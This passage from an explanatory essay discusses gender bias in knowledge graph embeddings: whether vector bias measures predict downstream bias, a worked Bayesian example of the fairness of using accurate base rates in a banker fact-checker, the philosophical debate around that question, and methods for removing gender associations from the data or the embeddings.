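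The audits by Bourli, by Radstok and colleagues and by Das, Soni and colleagues provide evidence about only the first step, because they did not feed accepted predictions back into a graph. Observing the loop would require marking which triples came from predictions and tracking the gender shares through several versions of the graph and the model.

Reusing embeddings could slow the feedback loop. Kraft and Usbeck note that good embeddings are expensive to train, so developers often train them once and adapt them for different systems. Newly added predictions then take longer to affect those systems, but the systems also keep using old gender shares after the graph has improved.

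A language model's errors could also enter Wikidata through a longer loop, in which models draw on Wikipedia and influence articles that editors then use as sources. Kronk cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts in which chatbots cited or paraphrased Wikipedia for 58% of definitional and factual queries, and an estimate that 57% of academic articles published in 2025 showed signs of language-model influence. Neither figure measures how often errors reach Wikidata this way.

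### Do measures on vectors predict behavior?

An auditor with only the embeddings would want to know whether the one-step measure or the projection predicts a gender effect in use. The most relevant research is on word embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings more or less biased, measured each version with the word embedding association test, and trained other systems on it. These systems either identified which person a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between the bias in the vectors and the bias in the systems.

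Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures often concerned different biases. The vector test used words about careers and family, mathematics, science and the arts, while the pronoun test used professions. Correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.11 with the original word lists, but rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 when both tests used the same profession words. For hate speech and gender, the correlations remained weak even with matched words, ranging from −0.14 to 0.33.

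*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the test data in language models. A vector measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when computed on a different dataset.

Katô and Miyao created their 45 embeddings by deliberately strengthening or weakening the associations of profession words and closely related words. Their results show that changing those associations changes how a system handles pronouns, but the correlation could be much weaker among ordinary embeddings, which may differ less in bias and more in other ways.

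For knowledge graphs, the link between measured bias and gender gaps in results should be closest when a model predicts professions, because the one-step measure is a change in the same scores the application uses. The number of women in a list also depends on the other facts about each person and the length of the list. Film recommendations and answers about birthplaces are further from what the measure tests, so there is less reason to expect it to predict gender gaps there.

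A good score on a bias test of the vectors also doesn't show that an application is fair. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, an embedding with a bias score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score between sentences that matched gender stereotypes and sentences that reversed them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Kraft and Usbeck therefore recommend testing for bias in the application itself.

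## Whether an accurate base rate can be unfair to use

Fisher and colleagues give fact checking as an example of how a learned association could do harm. A fact checker estimates how likely a new triple is to be correct before adding it to a knowledge base. If it relies on biased embeddings, it will accept the claim that someone is a politician less readily for a woman than for a man. The mistake is easy to identify when the embeddings exaggerate the gender imbalance among politicians, but it is harder to say what is wrong when the system uses an accurate base rate.

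Suppose a system checks claims that someone is a banker and accepts those with an estimated probability above 50%. In the population it covers, the profession rates are 10% for men and 1% for women. The evidence about one man and one woman is equally strong, because both appear in a business directory that lists bankers 20 times as often as other people, whatever their gender. This factor of 20 is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate:

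odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The man's odds of being a banker rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%, so the system accepts the claim about him. The woman's odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or 17%, so it rejects the claim about her. The likelihood ratio must exceed 9 for him and 99 for her, so the evidence about her has to be 11 times as strong.

### The defence from accuracy

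The argument for using the rates has three premises:

1. The rates are true.
2. Using them reduces errors.
3. The purpose of the system is to reduce errors.

Suppose the system checks one claim about each of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the directory lists 80% of bankers and 4% of everyone else.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers in the directory | 800 | 80 |
| Other people in the directory | 360 | 396 |
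| Chance that a listed person is a banker | 69% | 17% |

A system that uses gender accepts all 1,160 men in the directory as bankers and rejects all 476 women. It makes 440 mistakes, because 360 of the men are not bankers and 80 of the women are. A system that ignores gender starts everyone at the overall rate of 5.5%, and being listed in the directory raises that to 54%. It therefore accepts everyone listed and makes 756 mistakes. Both systems also miss the same 220 bankers who are not in the directory, so using gender prevents 316 mistakes overall.

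It also shuts out every woman, although women are 9% of the bankers. If the system ignores gender, it errs the other way. Women then make up 29% of the people it accepts, and most of them are accepted wrongly. When base rates differ and the evidence is imperfect, no useful rule satisfies every fairness criterion, so failing one does not refute the defence. The defence's premises are more open to doubt.

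### Whose rates they are

Rates from Wikidata include many people who worked when banks hired few women. The woman in the example can be compared with a narrower group, such as people of her age, country and education. If more than 4.8% of the women in that group are bankers, the directory entry is enough to raise the probability that she is a banker above 50%.

An even better comparison is with other people about whom someone has made the same claim, because editors don't submit names at random. If nine in ten such claims are true, for women and men alike, the claim about each person starts with a 90% probability of being true, and the directory raises both probabilities above 99%. Claims about women might be wrong more often, but a developer would have to learn that by checking past claims, not from the proportion of women who are bankers.

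*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) argues that a statistic can be accurate without being projectable, that is, without carrying over to new cases. A count at a ski resort in January might correctly find that 60% of visitors wear goggles, but anyone who expects the same in July has misunderstood what the figure depends on. Munton argues that believing a statistic includes an implicit idea of when it holds. If that idea is wrong, the belief leads to bad inferences even though the number is right. This flaw can affect statistics on any subject, so Munton's objection does not rely on a moral premise.

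Applying the banker rates to another woman may be unfair if the factors that kept women at 1% of recorded bankers don't apply to her. Past hiring practices, for example, may not affect her at all.

The defence also applies only to systems that use the true rates, and an embedding model does not store figures such as 10% and 1%. For example, a checker built on Fisher and colleagues' TransE scores would treat being a woman as stronger evidence against being a banker than against being a priest, although men make up a larger share of priests than of bankers in the data.

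### When better evidence is available

Using the rates reduces errors compared with ignoring gender, but a developer can also use other information, such as a person's employer. Suppose 20% of the men and 2% of the women work for a bank, and half of the bank employees of each gender are bankers. The profession rates are still 10% and 1%. If the system has a record that someone works for a bank, the starting probability that the person is a banker is 50% for both genders, and the directory raises it to 95%.

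If the directory still lists 80% of bankers and 4% of other people, both inside and outside banks, the system now accepts 840 men and 84 women. It makes 44 mistakes about listed people instead of 440. Women are 9% of the people it accepts, which matches their share of the bankers, although the calculation never uses gender.

Real employers' records might show that women at banks are more often clerks than men are, in which case gender would still carry some information. But even if only 20% of the women at banks were bankers, the directory would raise the probability to 83%, well above the threshold. Gender can therefore be statistically informative without changing the decision.

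The better evidence is often missing. Radstok and colleagues report that over 97% of people in Wikidata have no recorded religion and over 83% have no recorded language. A system that finds no employer has to use whatever else the record contains, which usually includes gender. The accuracy defence is strongest for these sparse records. However, a developer can also search for more information, and the case for using gender then depends on how much time and money that would take.

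### What the mistakes cost

A threshold of 50% treats a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as equally bad. More generally, a system that minimises expected cost should accept a claim when

probability > cost of a wrong acceptance / (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)

If a wrong rejection is five times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the threshold falls to 16.7%. The woman's probability is 16.8%, so the system accepts both claims, although the base rates and evidence haven't changed.

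Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on how the graph is used. A recruiter searching it for candidates loses little by looking at someone who isn't a banker, but a banker missing from the results may miss out on a job. In an encyclopedia, a false statement about a living person could be worse than an omission. Accepting all the listed women would add 80 true statements and 396 false ones to the graph.

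The premise that the system exists to reduce errors also implies that it doesn't matter who bears them. Using gender lowers the total by 316, but the system now misses all 100 female bankers and only 200 of the 1,000 male ones. A developer who thinks the graph should also give a fair picture of who works in banking has a reason to give up some accuracy on individual claims. That reason is stronger if the system's decisions are used in the next count of bankers.

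### Gendler's dilemma

People are usually advised to use base rates when they reason. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) takes an example from a CIA training text. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian jet, in an area where 15% of the jets are Cambodian and 85% are Vietnamese. Most people put the chance that the jet was Cambodian well above 50%. The correct figure is 41%, because the rarity of Cambodian jets outweighs the pilot's reliability. The woman in the banker example gets a low probability for the same reason.

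Gendler compares this with an experience of the Black historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, and a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black, so the woman's error does not seem to have been neglect of the base rate.

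She had better evidence in plain view, since the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Gendler allows that the base rate may have been lopsided enough to make the guess rational anyway.

Gendler argues that people who reject racial stereotypes but live in a society structured by race face a dilemma. They can avoid learning certain true base rates and be less well informed, or they can learn them and use mental effort to control the associations that follow. In one set of experiments she describes, white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black student than after talking to a white one, and the effect was larger for those with stronger negative associations. She concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

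This is a claim about costs, not a recommendation to use the rates. Gendler discusses a study by Tetlock and colleagues in which people let insurers charge more in riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. She counts ignoring the correlation as an epistemic cost, but adds that sharing the financial burden may be fair, and that someone could consider the rate and then decide not to use it.

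A program can set a rate aside more easily than a person can. A checker that stores the rates in a table can leave them out of certain calculations without the mental effort that Gendler describes. The only remaining drawback is the loss of accuracy, which a developer can estimate, as with the 316 mistakes in the example.

Others doubt that even people face the dilemma. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* calls Gendler's conclusion "purported bad news" and promises good news in reply. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) accepts that people absorb discriminatory information from their surroundings, but argues that not all of it becomes active, and that people can avoid triggering the biased associations by changing their immediate environment.

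Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, argues that there can be good epistemic reasons to neglect a base rate. Matching beliefs closely to the evidence helps people learn how the world is but may hinder them from learning how it could be. A child whose books show bankers in their true gender proportions may conclude that women cannot become bankers. Munton has applied the argument to children's books and to rules that restrict gender stereotypes.

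The argument applies better to a system that suggests careers than to one that checks facts. A fact checker has to establish whether a particular woman is a banker, and knowing that she could have been one is not enough to establish that she is.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Rima Basu argues that a belief based on an accurate rate can itself wrong someone. In her example, a philosopher named Jim mistakes another guest at a conference dinner for a waiter and asks why his water is late. Most of the waiters share the guest's skin color and most philosophers do not, so Jim's evidence supported his guess. Basu argues that apologizing only for the request would be inadequate, because Jim also wronged the guest by what he believed.

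Basu uses several further cases to argue that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and nobody acts on it. In one, a racist hermit sees a photograph of a man named Sanjeev and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. Sanjeev has in fact just cooked curry, and he will never learn of the hermit's belief. Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs him.

Basu's explanation draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between being involved with people and observing them as one might observe planets. Jim treated the guest as something to predict. Basu adds that such mistakes do more harm to members of marginalised groups, who depend more on other people's recognition for their self-respect. A white man mistaken for staff at a Beyoncé concert is therefore wronged less.

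The natural objection is that beliefs should depend only on the facts. Basu discusses a version from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that reasons for belief do not depend on people's relationships with one another. She replies that even if only evidence can support a belief, something has to determine how much evidence is enough, and relationships can affect that. People expect their friends to need more evidence than strangers would before thinking badly of them.

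In *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2020), Basu separates this reply from the claim that beliefs can wrong people. The doctrine of moral encroachment says that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified, while doxastic wronging concerns the role beliefs play in relationships.

Defenders of purely evidential standards reject one or both doctrines. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* begins with a case much like Jim's, in which a party guest takes the only non-white guest for a caterer, but denies that the wrong lies in the belief. In the Journal Entries interview *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), Gardiner argues that morality does not affect whether evidence justifies a belief. In her view, racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence does not support them or because they involve mistakes in statistical reasoning.

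Gardiner's position accounts for much of what can go wrong with the banker rates, including using the wrong population and neglecting better evidence. It helps less when the statistics are sound. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018), Basu calls this the problem of the "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs an unjust world may justify. An evidentialist can still object to how someone acts on such a belief. That objection may be enough for a fact checker, since rejecting a claim is an action with its own consequences.

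Doxastic wronging is hard to apply directly to the checker. A formula that returns 17% does not stand in a relationship with the woman or fail to respect her, though an editor who reads the figure and dismisses her claim might. Moral encroachment is easier to apply, because developers can require more evidence before a system reaches a conclusion. But requiring more evidence to conclude that she is not a banker does not make it easier to conclude that she is, so it supports leaving the question open.

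### Estimating and accepting

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger bases a similar recommendation on the difference between estimating a probability and accepting a claim. Accepting a claim means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. People have to do this constantly. For example, someone who plans to stop for groceries does not first work out the chance that the shop has burned down.

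Bolinger allows acceptance if the remaining doubt is too small to change what the person should do, given how bad a mistake would be. Otherwise, the evidence must be of a kind that rules out error in a way a bare frequency cannot, as an eyewitness report might.

Two legal examples illustrate the second condition. If 500 people attend an event that sold 25 tickets, each of them is 95% likely to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to fine one of them on that basis alone. If a company owns 90% of a town's buses, a court should not hold it liable for a bus accident on market share alone, although testimony from a witness who is right 80% of the time could be enough. Relying on market share would make the company pay for every accident that lacked better evidence, whereas a witness's mistakes would not all count against the same company.

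The banker system treats women as that court would treat the bus company. When the evidence has a likelihood ratio between 9 and 99, the system accepts the claim about a man but rejects the same claim about a woman, which puts all 80 female bankers in the directory at a disadvantage.

Repetition matters in Bolinger's account of the Cosmos Club too. One guest's mistake about Franklin might be trivial, but many people use race to guess at social status, so the same individuals face the same mistake repeatedly, and it limits their opportunities. Each person who relies on the stereotype adds to that harm, which makes the guess morally worse. The same reasoning applies to gender, especially if many systems drew their rates from one graph, because a woman rejected by one system would then tend to be rejected by the others.

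Bolinger still allows demographic statistics to inform a probability estimate in some cases. According to Bolinger, the philosopher Sarah Moss is stricter. Moss holds that predictions about people must allow for the possibility that an individual will choose differently from others in the group, so a group statistic rarely justifies even a high estimate. Applied consistently, this view would also count against using the man's starting rate of 10%, and it might count against using the bank employees' rate of 50%. A checker that could use neither rate would have little basis for an estimate.

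A developer could put Bolinger's distinction into practice by accepting claims above 95%, rejecting those below 5% and leaving the rest open. Both claims in the example would stay open until there was more evidence. The inequality would remain, because reaching 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 171 for the man and 1,881 for the woman, which is 11 times as high. If reviewers worked through the most probable claims first, she would also wait longer. But the system would no longer treat her claim as settled, and her employer's records could still confirm or refute it.

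### Nuns, sopranos and presidents

Some roles have been held only by men. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, collected all popes, five-star US generals and US presidents from DBpedia, added their genders and ran a program that looks for general rules. Because the data contained no counterexamples, the program learned with very high confidence that anyone in these roles is male.

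Janowicz and colleagues argue that the three rules are "correct for different reasons". Popes are male by definition. The rank of five-star general is no longer in use, so the rule covers every case but will never produce a new fact. The rule about presidents also fits all the data, but it conflicts with the social consensus that a woman can hold the office. Janowicz and colleagues do not want a question-answering system to tell users that only men can become president.

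The table extends the comparison to other roles. The counts for nun, soprano and banker come from the Wikidata copy that Fisher and colleagues used, and those for football players come from their Freebase subset. The figure for presidents is the number of people who have held the office.

| Role | Men | Women | Main source of the imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | 8 | 1,754 | Definition of the role |
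| Soprano | 2 | 110 | Vocal range |
| Association football player | 13,321 | 227 | Separate leagues and unequal coverage |
| US president | 45 | 0 | History |
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | History, hiring and coverage |

Gender is a condition of being a nun or a pope, so a checker can treat a mismatch as a contradiction, like a date of death earlier than a date of birth. It should not automatically reject the profession, because for the eight men recorded as nuns, the error could be in either the gender triple or the profession triple. The condition also depends on an institution's rules, which can change.

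Fisher and colleagues describe baritone as potentially male by definition. The two male sopranos in the data suggest that sopranos have a strong tendency to be female, but are not female by definition. Physical differences between men's and women's voices explain most of the imbalance and will also affect next year's singers, so by Munton's standard the rate for sopranos is much more projectable than the one for bankers. Using it as weak evidence seems reasonable, but treating it as a definition would exclude men who sing soprano.

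Whether it is fair to use gender for footballers depends on which fact the system is checking. Gender is good evidence of whether someone plays for a particular men's team, because men and women play in separate leagues. It is much weaker evidence of whether someone plays football for a living, since women's leagues employ footballers too. Women make up 1.7% of the football players in the Freebase subset, partly because its coverage is uneven. A system could therefore use gender for the relation that links players to teams and ignore it for occupation.

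The rule about presidents is a poor guide even on evidential grounds alone. If a checker gives a woman a starting probability of zero, multiplying her odds by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero, so the checker would reject the first female president whatever the evidence. A run of 45 men does not justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a 1 in 47 chance (about 2%) that the next new president will be a woman. Information about the actual candidates should quickly replace that figure.

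Kraft and Usbeck use the same example to distinguish factuality from fairness. A graph that contains only male presidents represents the world correctly, but a prediction that only men can hold the office would be false under US law. They conclude that knowledge graphs may be suitable as records of historical facts but not for inferring various human attributes. They prefer inferences to start from the world as it should be.

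That preference is difficult to apply to a fact checker. The claim that a woman was president in 1950 is false regardless of how the world should have been, and the system can check it against the list of presidents without any rule about gender. An ideal of equal representation is more relevant to suggestions about what people might become. For unrecorded facts about existing people, such as whether someone is a banker, neither the historical rate nor the ideal one is necessarily right.

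### Who should decide

Nun and banker both have large gender imbalances, so counts alone cannot show whether an imbalance comes from a definition, a physical difference or past exclusion. Keidar and colleagues note that earlier debiasing studies relied on users to specify biased relations by hand, and they propose a way to find these relations automatically. Such a search can flag an imbalance, but a person still has to judge its cause.

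Developers of each application are well placed to decide initially when to use gender, because the harm from a mistake depends on the application. They could publish a list of the roles for which their system uses gender, with reasons. A training method in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, by Fisher, Mittal and colleagues, makes such a list practical by treating gender as irrelevant unless a developer adds it back. Kraft and Usbeck recommend publishing each model with a contact for complaints and a description of its intended use, data and limitations, which could include the list.

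Developers should not have the final say, because most of the harm falls on the female bankers whom the system rejects. Many of these women will never know that it assessed them. They need a way to find out and to submit better evidence. Where a system affects access to jobs, there is also a strong case for public rules that a company cannot override.

Janowicz and colleagues object that debiasing is not neutral, because it depends on social norms that differ between countries. They also ask whether debiasing methods could be used for censorship and manipulation. For instance, a government could declare the association between an ethnic minority and imprisonment a harmful bias and have it removed, which would hide evidence of persecution.

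People can disagree about the recorded facts as well as about norms. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which Demartini asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain and received conflicting answers. Demartini proposed asking contributors for supporting evidence and keeping track of their backgrounds, which leaves the disagreement visible. Janowicz and colleagues likewise think that having many graphs and classification schemes from different sources offers some protection, although it also makes results more variable.

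The censorship objection is strongest against changing the record. Deleting male bankers or inventing female presidents would falsify it, and Fisher and colleagues rule out correcting history in this way. Making a fact checker ignore gender when it assesses a new claim removes no recorded fact, so anyone can still count the male and female bankers in the graph. But the correction still affects the record, because claims that the checker accepts become part of it. Labelling those triples as predictions and keeping the rules public would let outsiders see how a correction had changed the graph.

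Leaving the rates in place is also a value judgment. A developer who keeps the 50% threshold and the historical rates has decided that a wrong rejection is no worse than a wrong acceptance, and that women should need 11 times as much evidence. That decision deserves the same public explanation as a decision to ignore gender.

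## Removing the association from the data or from the embeddings

Developers can try to weaken a learned association by changing the graph, the training procedure or the finished vectors. Only changing the graph alters the base rates that the model learns from. Some methods lower a bias score but leave much of the gender information in the embeddings, so a lower score doesn't prove that a correction has worked.

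The most obvious correction is to delete all gender triples before training. Arduini and colleagues found that this is not enough, because the vectors still captured gender from the rest of the graph.

### Adding real women

Radstok and colleagues argue that the people who prepare the data are responsible for making it representative. They increased the number of women in Wikidata12k from 717 to 3,610 while keeping the same 4,905 men. They drew the women from full Wikidata and favored those whose facts fitted the benchmark. This avoids adding places or employers that appear only in women's records.

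Balancing raised women's share of the predictions in every profession tested. Radstok and colleagues conclude that it improves the models' predictions overall, but they tested only the gender mix of the lists, not accuracy.

They also didn't test whether individual scores still depended on gender. In principle, balancing can weaken that dependence by making gender less informative. In the invented population, adding 143 female engineers would raise the share of women who are engineers from 4% to 16%, the same as for men. A model that uses only gender would then give everyone the same score.

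The number of women to add depends on which base rate the developer wants to equalise. Radstok and colleagues wanted equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so they added 1,413 female football players. If no other women had been added to the graph, about 285 would have been enough to make women in the benchmark as likely as men to be football players.

Every added fact is true, but the proportions in the balanced graph do not match any real population. Women are 26.5% of its physicists, compared with 11.2% in full Wikidata. The method also needs a larger graph to draw on, so it cannot balance full Wikidata. Even a small benchmark can remain unbalanced. After balancing, DBpedia15k still had 188 male sports managers and only 31 female ones, probably because full DBpedia contained few other women in that role.

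### Why synthetic women did not help

Before adding real women, Radstok and colleagues tried SMOTE, a standard technique that creates new examples of a rare group by interpolating between existing ones. After training the embeddings, they sorted people into ten groups, one for each combination of five professions and two genders. They then used SMOTE to generate vectors until every group was as large as the largest, about 1,850 male football players, but the predictions remained unbalanced.

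Radstok and colleagues suspect that the new women simply joined the existing clusters of women. The formula for interpolation supports this. If *a* and *b* are the vectors of two real women, a synthetic woman has the vector

*a* + *t* (*b* − *a*), with *t* between 0 and 1

A synthetic woman's position along the gender direction always lies between the positions of the two women she is made from. If those two are at 0.3 and 0.5 on the female side, no synthetic woman made from them can be closer to the middle than 0.3. In a group with only two women, such as the physicists in Wikidata12k, all the synthetic women would lie on a single line.

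Another problem is that SMOTE worked on vectors that had already been trained, so the synthetic women could not move the physicist vector towards them. The real women in the data did move it when Radstok and colleagues retrained the models.

### Inventing people and deleting facts

Du and colleagues tested two other changes to the data, mainly to illustrate uses for their bias measures. In the first, they added invented people of the less common gender to a profession until the gap between men and women had halved, giving each person only a gender and a profession. They then retrained TransE and recalculated the group score, which is positive when a profession leans male.

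| Profession | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.0730 | 0.0432 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.0216 | 0.0022 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.0767 | −0.0653 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.0980 | −0.0916 | 7% |

Halving the gap between the numbers of men and women always gives the less common gender at least a third of the profession. For nurses, this meant adding 215 men to the 36 real ones, which raised men's share from 7% to 35% but hardly changed the score. Du and colleagues take this as further evidence that a profession's score depends on more than its gender share.

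The invented men may also have been poor substitutes for real ones. They had no employers, birthplaces or awards, so the model could not learn from them how such facts relate to nursing. It is unclear whether the new score includes them. If it does, they make up 86% of the male nurses, and the small change suggests they fit the profession about as badly as the real men do.

The second method deletes the facts that contribute most to a profession's lean toward one gender. Du and colleagues did this to check their influence estimates, and it changed the scores far more than random deletions did. The published comparison includes only group scores, so it doesn't show how much the deletions reduced accuracy.

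Because most of the influential facts state someone's profession, correcting "singer" in this way would mostly delete true statements that particular men are singers.

Adding invented people and deleting facts both make the graph less accurate. An invented female physicist is a false record that a query for people could return. Deleting the fact that someone is a singer adds no false statement to the graph, but training could then use the missing triple as a negative example and teach the model that the person is not a singer.

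Du and colleagues point out that adding people keeps all the original information. Developers can also make the changes in a copy of the graph used only for training, and filter invented people out of the answers. This leaves the public record unchanged, but the model still learns from false proportions. That matters if its users expect the predictions to match the real proportions.

### Training against a gender predictor

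Adversarial methods leave the facts alone and make gender harder to predict from people's vectors. The method that Fisher, Mittal and colleagues published in 2020 works during training:

1. The model learns to score recorded triples above corrupted ones, as usual.
2. A second part of the loss penalises vectors that reveal a person's gender.
3. Training balances the two parts, which pushes all vectors towards neutrality by default.
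4. For professions on a list of exceptions, such as nun, the model adds gender back before calculating the score.

In a model like TransE, restoring gender could mean adding one shared "female" vector to every woman's vector, but only when scoring the listed professions. The gender relation would also need an exception, since the model cannot predict a missing gender from neutral vectors.

Fisher, Mittal and colleagues report that their corrected embeddings predict triples almost as accurately as ordinary ones and take only slightly longer to train. They say earlier methods took at least eight times as long and lost much more accuracy.

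Arduini and colleagues apply the same idea to finished vectors. Their system has two small neural networks. A filter takes a person's vector and returns an altered version, and a discriminator tries to predict the person's gender from that version. Both networks train on the quantity

λ × (average squared distance between original and filtered vectors) + (average log-probability that the discriminator assigns to the true gender)

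Training adjusts the filter to minimize this objective and the discriminator to maximize it. The first term keeps the filter from erasing everything, and λ sets how much weight that gets. The method needs only the vectors of the people to be filtered, whereas an earlier method by Bose and Hamilton needed all the graph's triples to preserve other information.

Arduini and colleagues tested the filter on a cleaned DBpedia subset of about 200,000 triples, with embeddings from TransH and the related model TransD. After training the filter, they trained new networks to predict gender and one of 44 occupations from the filtered vectors. The ranges cover two settings of λ and two training lengths.

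| Prediction accuracy | TransH | TransD |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, original vectors | 67% | 68% |
| Gender, filtered vectors | 44–54% | 50–51% |
| Occupation, original vectors | 49% | 49% |
| Occupation, filtered vectors | 48–49% | 41–44% |

Accuracy in predicting gender fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, both for people with many facts in the graph and for people with few. Occupation accuracy stayed constant with TransH but fell by five to eight points with TransD, although Arduini and colleagues say that it stayed constant.

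Some loss is expected, because hiding gender completely also means hiding facts related to it. In the invented population, someone who knows only who has an engineering degree can guess gender correctly 57.5% of the time. A filter that brings this down to 50% would have to hide who has a degree, which model A uses to find engineers.

Complete removal is therefore a much stronger correction than ending a model's dependence on the gender triple. If a vector contained no information about gender, every prediction based on it would satisfy demographic parity, whatever the base rates. Complete removal would correct both the college model and model B, but it would also prevent model A from working.

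Nobody can be sure in practice that removal is complete. Radstok and colleagues object that a vector is neutral only relative to the predictor used in training, and that a more powerful predictor might still detect gender. Arduini and colleagues trained new predictors for their final test, which is better than reusing the old one, but these were also small neural networks. One of the TransH results, 44% accuracy, also doesn't show that gender had disappeared, because reversing that predictor's answers would give 56%, although chance could explain a difference of this size.

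### Subtracting the gender direction

Bourli corrects the vectors of professions and leaves people's vectors unchanged. If *d* is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

new profession = profession − λ (profession · *d*) *d*

The setting λ controls the strength of the correction, from 0 for none to 1 for complete removal. (It has no connection with the λ in the adversarial filter.) Taking the dot product of both sides with *d* gives the new projection:

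new profession · *d* = (1 − λ) (profession · *d*)

Setting λ = 0.5 halves the projection, and setting λ = 1 reduces it to zero, whatever the data or the model. In Bourli's results for TransE, the average projection fell accordingly, from 0.14 to 0.07 and then to 0 for female professions, and from 0.07 to 0.04 and then to 0 for male professions. These figures confirm that she carried out the subtraction correctly, but they are not evidence that it made predictions fairer.

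She also reports that professions ended up equally similar to "male" and "female". With TransE, the average cosine for female professions changed from 0.11 to 0.12 for "male" and from 0.14 to 0.12 for "female". If the two gender vectors have equal length, this result is guaranteed too, because a profession with zero projection has the same dot product with both.

After the correction with λ = 1, moving a person's vector along the gender direction no longer changes how TransE ranks professions for that person. But recording someone's gender can also move their vector in other directions. In the example, the gender triple moved Anna's vector by (−0.32, 0.16), and only the first component lies along the gender direction. This shift lowered nurse's squared distance relative to banker's by 0.96 before the correction, and still lowers it by 0.32 afterward.

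People queries can go wrong in a different way. The table shows the scores for Anna, after training on her gender triple, and for Ben, with and without the full correction.

| Score | banker | chemist | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, original | −0.54 | −0.82 | −0.97 |
| Ben, original | −0.20 | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Anna, corrected | −0.51 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Ben, corrected | −1.02 | −1.08 | −1.56 |

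All three professions now have a projection of zero on the gender direction, but Anna ranks above Ben for each of them because the two people's vectors still differ by gender. After adding the occupation relation, Anna is 0.48 from zero along that direction and Ben is 1.0 from it, so she is closer to any profession at zero. A dot-product score avoids this problem because it multiplies each person's position along the gender direction by the profession's, which is zero.

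Bourli's tests on predictions are therefore more informative than the projections. She counted the professions for which the top 10 people included at least the expected number from the dominant gender. This count fell with λ = 0.5 and further with λ = 0.8, so the correction changed who appeared in the lists.

It also reduced accuracy somewhat. For the 40 professions with the strongest gender lean, she measured how often the correct answer was in the top ten.

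| Model | No correction | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 76% | 74% | 71% |
| TransH | 79% | 78% | 77% |

The loss should be smaller for other professions, since the correction changes their vectors less. TransH's smaller loss may not be an advantage, because a correction in the gender relation's plane may have less effect on the model's occupation predictions.

Editing only the profession vectors lets the model keep predicting people's gender and lets a developer exempt a profession such as nun by leaving its vector unchanged.

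### Recovering gender after a correction

If a correction only hides gender from one measure, other measures should still detect it. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) tested this on word embeddings corrected by two methods. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, like Bourli's, subtracts the gender direction from the vectors after training. The other method confines most gender information to one coordinate during training, so that users can drop that coordinate.

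The researchers first recorded each word's gender lean in the original embeddings. They then checked whether they could recover that lean from the corrected embeddings, after excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition.

| Test | Subtraction, before | Subtraction, after | Training method, before | Training method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the words' lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
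| A classifier predicts the lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Professions' lean correlates with number of male neighbors | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Gonen and Goldberg ran the clustering test on the 1,000 most gendered words. They trained the classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

Subtracting the gender direction from word embeddings hardly changes how similar most words are to one another. Afterward, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

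Their tests do not fully separate gender from subject matter. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female ones included "mums" and "breastfeeding". A classifier could score well by telling sport from childcare, even if no other trace of gender remained. As with the college model, a correction that removed these similarities would also remove part of what the words mean.

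For knowledge graphs, the closest equivalent is a clustering test in Bourli's thesis, which covered religion, nationality and ethnicity but not gender. She grouped profession vectors before and after a correction with λ = 0.8, and found that the groups became more balanced but many were still skewed. This correction leaves a fifth of each projection in place, so the remaining skew could come from that fifth or from other directions. Repeating the test with λ = 1 would help to tell which.

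*MONET* (2019) describes a training method for ordinary graphs that makes the vectors orthogonal to a sensitive attribute. In a network of 1,107 political blogs, it reduced the measured leakage of political affiliation to the limits of numerical precision. That result follows from the method's design, much as Bourli's zero projections do. A test with a nonlinear classifier is stronger evidence, because the design doesn't guarantee its result. In that test, *MONET* leaked less than the other methods compared, including an adversarial one.

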